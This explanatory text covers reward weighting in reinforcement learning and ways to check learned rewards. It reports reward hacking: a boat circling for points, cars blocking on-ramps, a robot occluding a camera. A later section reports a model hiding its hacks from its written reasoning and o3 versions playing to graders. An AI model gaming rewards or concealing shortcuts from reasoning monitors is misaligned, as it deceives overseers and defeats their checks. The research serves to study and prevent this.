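Liu and colleagues found that moderate changes to these weights had little effect. When they kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points and did not consistently rise. It rose clearly only when the length weight was 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Also, once every answer in a group is short enough, they all receive the same length reward, which then contributes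 nothing at any weight.

Changing the reward itself worked better. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its accuracy before training, but the share of overlong answers rose to 12.3%. With this reward, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a designer would expect.

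The same change would help the delivery robot. Suppose it earns 1 plus w for each unit of energy it saves below 10 if the parcel arrives, and nothing otherwise. With ordinary returns, A earns 0.95, B earns 0.80 × (1 + 6w) and C, which stands still, earns nothing. B is best for any w above about 0.031, and no positive w makes C best.

### When extra weight fails to steer

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested weights for three rewards when training language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The rewards, each between 0 and 1, measured whether a diagram followed the notation's rules, how simple it was, and how closely it matched a reference diagram. Invalid diagrams received −1. The training algorithm normalised the weighted total within groups of four answers.

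They compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weights that emphasised one reward at a time. These are the average scores of the valid diagrams from models first trained on example diagrams.

| Emphasis | Llama: rules | Llama: simplicity | Llama: match | Qwen: rules | Qwen: simplicity | Qwen: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Rules | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 |
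| Simplicity | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 |
| Match | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 |

With Llama, emphasising a reward lowered its own score in all three cases. With Qwen, only the emphasis on simplicity worked as intended, but it also made the diagrams break more rules. Emphasising the match to the reference produced the simplest diagrams and the worst match.

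Rombach and colleagues suggest that when four answers score nearly the same on the emphasised reward, their ranking depends on small, noisy differences. They also note that all three rewards depend on the same diagram, so pursuing one can damage the structure the others rely on. They didn't test either explanation separately.

The experiment also shows roughly how much results vary by chance. Rombach and colleagues implemented the equal-weight reward twice, in separate code. The resulting Llama models scored 0.926 and 0.869 on rules, a difference about as large as the effect of emphasising simplicity. When Llama started without the example diagrams, the same two rewards produced scores of 0.664 and 0.839, although the second model produced only 39 valid diagrams out of 105. The statistical tests compare diagrams from trained models, so they can't separate the effect of the weights from chance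 variation in training. The evidence is strong that 3:1:1 weights don't reliably steer models, but weaker that equal weights are generally best. Without the examples, Llama did better on all three measures with an emphasis on the match than with the equal-weight reward that scored 0.664.

### Moving weight towards what helps most

Rombach and colleagues propose adjusting the reward weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already introduced two ways to do this in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*.

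The first is for designers who already have preferred weights. After each training step, the program measures how much the new model extends the set of best trade-offs found so far. It does this with the hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that at least one model in the set matches or beats. If the new model increases the hypervolume by ΔHV, the program multiplies all rewards in the next step by

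0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV).

This changes the size of the rewards but not the balance between them, so it acts more like a learning rate than a set of weights. It should have no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. So the differences that Lu and colleagues report for GRPO, such as 85.0% accuracy against 83.2% in one setting, are probably due to chance.

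The second method does change the balance. Let Jᵢ be the average of reward i under the current policy. The program calculates the influence of each reward,

Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + … + ∇J_K),

where K is the number of rewards, multiplies weight i by exp(τ·Iᵢ), with τ a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A reward gains weight when learning it also improves the others, or when its own gradient is large. This is the one-step gradient for a weighted sum, with the plain sum of all the rewards as the task measure.

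Suppose that driving slightly more often raises the delivery robot's delivery reward at a rate of 3 and lowers its energy reward at a rate of 1. The two gradients sum to 2, so the influences are 3 × 2 = 6 and −1 × 2 = −2. With equal starting weights and τ = 0.1, one update changes the weights to 0.69 for delivery and 0.31 for energy.

Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the gradients are bounded and the step sizes have a finite sum. The bound is loose. With three rewards, gradients no longer than 1 and step sizes that sum to 1, it still allows one weight to grow to about 400 times another that started equal to it. The theorem also doesn't show that the final weights are good.

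They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared the gradient method with three fixed sets of weights. With GRPO, the gradient method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy (83.6%) and used 650 tokens per answer, compared with 831 to 861 for the fixed weights. With REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, it was best on all three measures. With a third algorithm, RLOO, one set of fixed weights was more accurate.

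The weight on conciseness fell from a third to about a fifth, yet the answers were shorter than with fixed weights. Conciseness was easy to learn, so it needed less weight. The clarity results are less informative, because the clarity reward only checked for signs of step-by-step reasoning, such as the words "first" and "second", which a model can learn to add just to raise its reward.

On two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were less accurate, and dynamic weights helped little. Changing the weights can direct learning to where progress is possible, but it can't remove a real conflict between rewards.

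### Moving weight towards missed targets

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, use a rule called AdaReward, which takes less computation because it needs only the average of each reward, not a separate gradient for each. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge which of two answers is better by writing out a discussion among several imagined speakers. The four rewards covered the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. The format reward levelled off after about 50 steps, while the others kept improving.

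AdaReward builds on GDPO and gives each reward a target. Every five steps, it calculates the gap δ, which is the target minus the current average reward, and a proposed weight:

w̃ = w·(1 + 0.5·δ) if the reward is below its target,

w̃ = w·(1 + 0.1·δ) otherwise.

The program keeps w̃ within fixed limits, then sets the new weight to 0.3·w + 0.7·w̃. The weight rises while a requirement isn't met, as a Lagrange multiplier does, but unlike a Lagrange multiplier it can't fall to zero.

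For example, the verdict reward has a target of 0.95 and a starting weight of 5. If its average is 0.65, the gap is 0.30, the proposed weight is 5.75, and the new weight is about 5.53. If the gap stayed at 0.30, the weight would almost reach its upper limit of 10 after eight updates. The format reward has a target of 0.99 and can't exceed 1, so its gap is never below −0.01 and its weight can fall by at most 0.07% per update. In practice, AdaReward works almost entirely by raising the weights of rewards that are below their targets.

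Qian and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights on two benchmarks for judges.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Adaptive weights helped with both GRPO and GDPO, and on RewardBench they helped at least as much as replacing GRPO with GDPO. Without them, reinforcement learning added little to what the model had already learned from examples. However, the comparison includes only one setting of fixed weights per algorithm, so better fixed weights might have achieved the same.

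People still have to set the targets, which were 0.95 for verdicts, 0.85 for discussion, 0.85 for efficiency and 0.99 for format. They must also choose the starting weights, the limits and the speed of adjustment, so the method has more settings than the four weights it adjusts. The targets are also hard to interpret. A wrong verdict can earn up to 0.7 if most speakers were right before the final judgement, so the verdict target of 0.95 doesn't mean 95% accuracy. Any answer that includes a discussion earns at most 0.8 for efficiency, so a model that always discussed could never reach the 0.85 target, and the efficiency weight would rise to its limit.

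### What changing weights optimise

When the weights are fixed and every reward is 0 or 1, GDPO does have a fixed objective, though not the obvious one. Let p_k be the probability that an answer to a particular question earns reward k. The standard deviation of that reward is √(p_k(1 − p_k)), so with large groups the average update follows

Σ w_k·∇p_k / √(p_k(1 − p_k)) = ∇ Σ 2w_k·arcsin(√p_k).

Normalising over the batch changes only the size of the step. GDPO therefore maximises a sum of curved functions of the success rates instead of the rates themselves. These functions are steepest near 0% and 100%, so raising the rate of correct formatting from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as raising the rate of correct answers from 50% to 51%. This is a reason to lower the weight on a reward that the model has nearly mastered.

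Lu and colleagues' gradient method also has a fixed objective, even though its weights change. They derive the weights at each step to improve the unweighted sum of all the rewards, in which one unit of any reward counts as much as one unit of any other. A designer who considers accuracy three times as important as conciseness has to include that factor in the sum.

AdaReward has no such sum. If the model can meet every target, the targets define the goal, although many different models may meet them. If the model can't meet some targets, their weights rise to the upper limits, and those limits help to determine the compromise. Until the targets are met or the weights reach their limits, the weights depend on the whole history of the gaps between the rewards and their targets. Two training runs could therefore reach the same model with different weights and then move in different directions,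 which couldn't happen if both were following the gradient of one fixed objective.

The weighted total is also a poor measure of progress when the weights change. If the verdict reward stays at 0.65 while its weight rises from 5 to 10, its contribution doubles from 3.25 to 6.5, although the model hasn't improved. Developers therefore need to track each reward separately and judge the model by a fixed measure, such as the benchmark accuracy that Qian and colleagues used.

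## Checking a learned reward before relying on it

Every automatic method produces a reward and some evidence that it works, usually the score of a policy trained on it. This evidence tends to be too favourable, because the method used the same score to help choose the reward. A designer who wants to reuse the reward with another robot or a newer algorithm needs evidence that the method did not use to choose it.

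### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in a benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

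This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based, which was also the problem with the bicycle that rode around its starting point. The boat's score was also the benchmark's measure of success, so a plot of it would have shown only steady improvement, but anyone who watched the boat could see that it never finished.

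### How an outer loop spreads a fault

Suppose a program tunes the boat's reward weights and uses the game's score as its task measure. A boat rewarded for progress around the course learns to finish, while one rewarded for hitting targets learns to circle. The program keeps the target reward because the circling boat scores higher. Every policy later trained on that reward also learns to circle, even if someone has since corrected the task measure.

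A larger search is also more likely to find a reward that exploits a fault in the success measure. Suppose the delivery robot's software counts a parcel as delivered whenever the cargo bay is empty, and 1% of candidate rewards lead to a robot that drops its parcels at the kerb. A designer who tries four rewards by hand, about the average in Booth and colleagues' experiment, has a 4% chance of trying at least one of these. A search over 400 rewards, as many as Eureka used per task, has a 98% chance. The designer might notice the parcels on the kerb, but the search program would record a success rate near 100% and rank that reward first.

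### Freeze the reward and train new policies

A good first test is to freeze the reward and train new policies from randomly initialised networks. A reward learned alongside one policy may be accurate only for the behaviours that policy produced during training.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. They learned rewards from comparisons of short clips, with a program standing in for the human judge. They varied how long the agent trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

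Longer training improved the original agent but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about bad running. A new policy starts by running badly, so the reward gives it poor guidance. The same experiment in small grid worlds didn't show a significant effect, so the problem may depend on the task.

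The test matters when a designer has to reuse the reward. A designer who needs only the original policy in its original environment can keep that policy and discard the reward.

Some methods, such as population-based training, change the reward weights during training. The designer then has to freeze the whole schedule of weights, because the final weights alone may not work for training a new policy.

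### Change the seed, the algorithm and the environment

Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to interpret. If some training runs fail when only the random seed has changed, the first success was partly luck. A few successes are weak evidence, since a reward that fails in 20% of training runs still has a 33% chance of producing five successful runs in a row. Even after ten successes in a row, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

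The next step is to try another algorithm, because Booth and colleagues' rankings of rewards barely correlated across algorithms. If the reward fails with the second algorithm, it may be overfitted to the first, or the second may need different settings. Training the second algorithm on the plain task measure helps show which explanation is right.

The designer should also train for longer than planned, because a short test can end before the true reward collapses. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which the training reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

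Changing the environment can reveal problems that running more seeds would not. With a new motor, the delivery robot stood still even though its reward was unchanged, and adding a single action broke Metoyer's searched reward. Useful variations include changes the designer expects after deployment and new, easy ways to earn each reward term.

### Use scores the search has not seen

The winner of a search gets an inflated score even when the task measure is fair. Suppose a program tests 100 candidate policies on 20 episodes each, and every policy has a true success rate of 50%. A typical candidate succeeds in about ten episodes, but the best of the 100 succeeds in 15.5 on average, so it appears to have a success rate of about 77% even though it is no better than the others.

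This is selection error, which the designer can correct by retesting the winner on new episodes, where its expected score is 50%. Testing every candidate on 200 episodes instead of 20 would reduce the winner's apparent success rate to about 59%, but would take ten times as much testing.

Selection error can also cause a better candidate to be rejected. If one of the 100 candidates truly succeeds 60% of the time and the others 50%, it has only about a 7% chance of being selected after 20 episodes each. Retesting the selected candidate on new episodes would correct its score but wouldn't identify the better one that was rejected.

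Testing on new episodes doesn't correct a faulty measure, because the robot that drops parcels at the kerb would empty its cargo bay in those episodes too. The designer also needs measures that weren't used in the search, such as whether customers received their parcels, how many parcels broke and how often pedestrians had to step aside.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation. A few autonomous cars were meant to improve traffic flow and were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. They learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. This raised the average because cars already on the motorway sped up, but the cars behind the blockage were stuck, so measuring total commuting time reveals the problem immediately.

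A held-out measure loses some of its value each time the designer acts on it. If ten rewards fail on customer complaints and the designer keeps the eleventh because it passes, the designer has used the complaint score to choose the reward. The final test then needs new data or another measure.

### Watch the behaviour and remove terms

Metrics cover only the problems somebody thought to measure, so people should also watch videos of the policy. Watching only random episodes is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the robot does something dangerous in 1% of trips, 20 random videos have an 18% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 videos. It helps to start with the episodes that have the highest training reward, where reward hacking should be most visible, and those where the training reward and a held-out measure disagree most.

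The camera's viewpoint also matters. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which earned it a high learned reward. Video from a second camera would have shown that the robot wasn't grasping the object.

Finally, the designer can remove one reward term at a time, retrain, and compare the results with the full reward's. With six terms and ten seeds, this takes 70 runs, including ten with nothing removed. If removing a term changes nothing, the term may be useless, or another term may do the same job. In Chiang and colleagues' navigation reward, the penalty for collisions and the reward for staying clear of obstacles overlap, so removing either one might have little effect while removing both causes crashes. Related terms therefore also need to be tested by removing them in pairs.

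Removing a potential-based term should change only how fast the policy learns. If fully trained policies behave differently without it, the likely causes are training that got stuck or a coding error, such as a non-zero potential in the final state.

A reward with fewer terms isn't necessarily safer. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, a set of clean rooms that earns more reward is never worse for the owner than one that earns less. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean. In this example, leaving terms out is safe as long as the missing terms together are worth no more to the owner than any single term that remains.

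### When training changes the evidence

Developers of language models often inspect a model's written reasoning for signs that it is taking shortcuts. This check becomes less reliable if training also affects that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model.

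During training, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. A developer who counted only those words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If actual hacks grew in line with the signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention grew from 11 to 46.

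In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Still, a developer who plans to use written reasoning as a check has good reason not to base any of the reward on it.

A language model may also behave well in a test because it has guessed what the test rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in a training run. The model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

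To measure whether a model follows graders' preferences or its developer's, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite style. The second learned the reverse. The grader gap is how often the first copy uses the style minus how often the second does. For example, rates of 80% and 30% give a gap of 50 percentage points, which means the model follows the graders' preference. A negative gap would mean it follows the developer's.

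They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, whether the grader was paired with the user or the developer. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader stayed close to zero. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

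To check the method, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results come from unfinished versions and don't show how often a released model behaves this way, but they do show why a high score on an honesty test can't distinguish an honest model from one that expects a reward for honesty.

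### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask when it would be safe to train on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In that case, a change of policy that improves one return can lower the other.

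Suppose the delivery robot's true energy weight is 0.03, but it trains with 0.05.

| Behaviour | True return | Training return |
|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| B (gentle) | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| C (standing still) | 0 | 0 |
| B on nine trips in ten, otherwise C | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The two rewards rank A, B and C in the same order. But if the robot switches from A to the mix in the last row, its training return rises from 0.45 to 0.54 while its true return falls from 0.65 to 0.61. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable once the robot can mix behaviours.

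Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the two rewards' weights point in even slightly different directions, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other.

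The theorem still applies when we consider only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list act differently, then for any true reward there is a different but unhackable reward that still distinguishes some of the policies. For A, B and C, an energy weight of 0.025 gives such a reward. It ties A with B and ranks both above C, so it never contradicts the true ranking.

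The definition is strict enough that the pair in the table counts as hackable, even though B is best under both rewards and a robot that finishes learning does exactly what the designer wants. The theorem doesn't limit how much true return a policy can lose, or show that training will pass through a bad change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, but conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a policy on such rewards in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

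### A small average error can hide a large loss

Designers often test a learned reward by comparing its predictions with true rewards on recorded behaviour. Because the recordings come from past policies, a low average error does not show that the predictions will be accurate for the next policy's behaviour.

Suppose one in 1,000 recorded trips ends with the parcel left at the kerb, an outcome whose true value is 0. The learned reward values that trip at 2 and is exactly right about every other trip, so its average error is only 0.002. A policy trained on this reward will leave every parcel at the kerb, because a completed delivery earns at most 1. The policy's regret, the true return it loses compared with the best policy, is the entire value of the deliveries.

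More generally, if a behaviour makes up a fraction p of the data, a learned reward with average error ε can overrate that behaviour by as much as ε/p. If every behaviour makes up at least a fraction p, the policy's regret is guaranteed to be at most ε/p. This is because the policy chooses a wrong behaviour only if the errors on that behaviour and on the best one add up to at least the regret. Each of these errors contributes at least p times its size to the average.

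If the data includes every possible behaviour, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but the required error can be impractically small. To keep the regret below 0.05 when the rarest behaviour makes up one trip in 1,000, the average error must be below 0.00005. With a million possible behaviours, the rarest makes up at most one trip in a million, so the limit drops to 0.00000005 or lower. If the data omits a behaviour, even a very low average error can't rule out a disastrous policy.

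### Staying close to a known policy

One response to both problems is to keep the new policy close to one whose behaviour people already know. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a known policy visits. Hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the known policy did. This is a less demanding standard than never misranking any two policies, and it leads to a useful bound:

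true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Here r is the correlation, and both improvements are in standard deviations of the reward under the known policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy is from the known one. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the known policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

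If the new policy always does something that the known one did half the time, the ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the amount to subtract is √(0.19 × 1) = 0.44 standard deviations, so any larger improvement on the proxy guarantees a true improvement. If the known policy did the same thing only 1% of the time, χ² is 99 and the proxy has to improve by more than 4.3 standard deviations to guarantee a true improvement. The bound fails if the new policy does anything the known one never did.

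Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty on the training reward and tested it with five seeds per setting. They compared it with the usual penalty for language models, the KL divergence, which measures changes in action probabilities rather than in what the policy visits. All numbers in the table are true rewards, so higher is better.

| Task | Known policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
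|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy produced policies that did worse than the known policy on every task. The type of penalty also matters. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little, but over many steps it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects this shift, which a penalty on actions largely misses.

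The results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method's results at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A designer without access to that reward would have to estimate the correlation from a sample and use the formula to set the strength. Staying close also limits how much a policy can improve. In the pandemic task, the penalised policy improved only about a tenth as much as one trained on the true reward.

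### Uncertain rewards and fresh judgements

A designer can also train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. McKinney and colleagues tried a simple version in a small world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside, so the learned reward for the outer room was mostly unreliable. When a single model overestimated it, new policies went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five models removed these failures in all 20 runs.

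Averaging the predictions of several reward models helps because their errors partly cancel. If five models make independent errors, the error of their average is typically 45% as large as a single model's. But models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, which averaging doesn't reduce. Planning for the worst of several plausible rewards, as in the tests of inverse reward design, is more cautious.

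Once the delivery robot starts leaving every parcel at the kerb, people can fill the gap in the data by judging those trips and adding them. If the new trips make up half of the data, overrating them by 2 produces an average error of 1 instead of 0.002, and retraining the reward corrects the error. OpenAI likewise suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well as the known policy.

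Each repair changes the reward, so the designer has to freeze it and test it again. A policy trained on the repaired reward may exploit a different fault, so people have to judge what that policy does, not only the behaviours that prompted the repair. Their evidence also has to be hard for the policy to manipulate. For a delivery robot, asking a sample of customers whether their parcels arrived is better than asking people to watch video from the robot's own camera.
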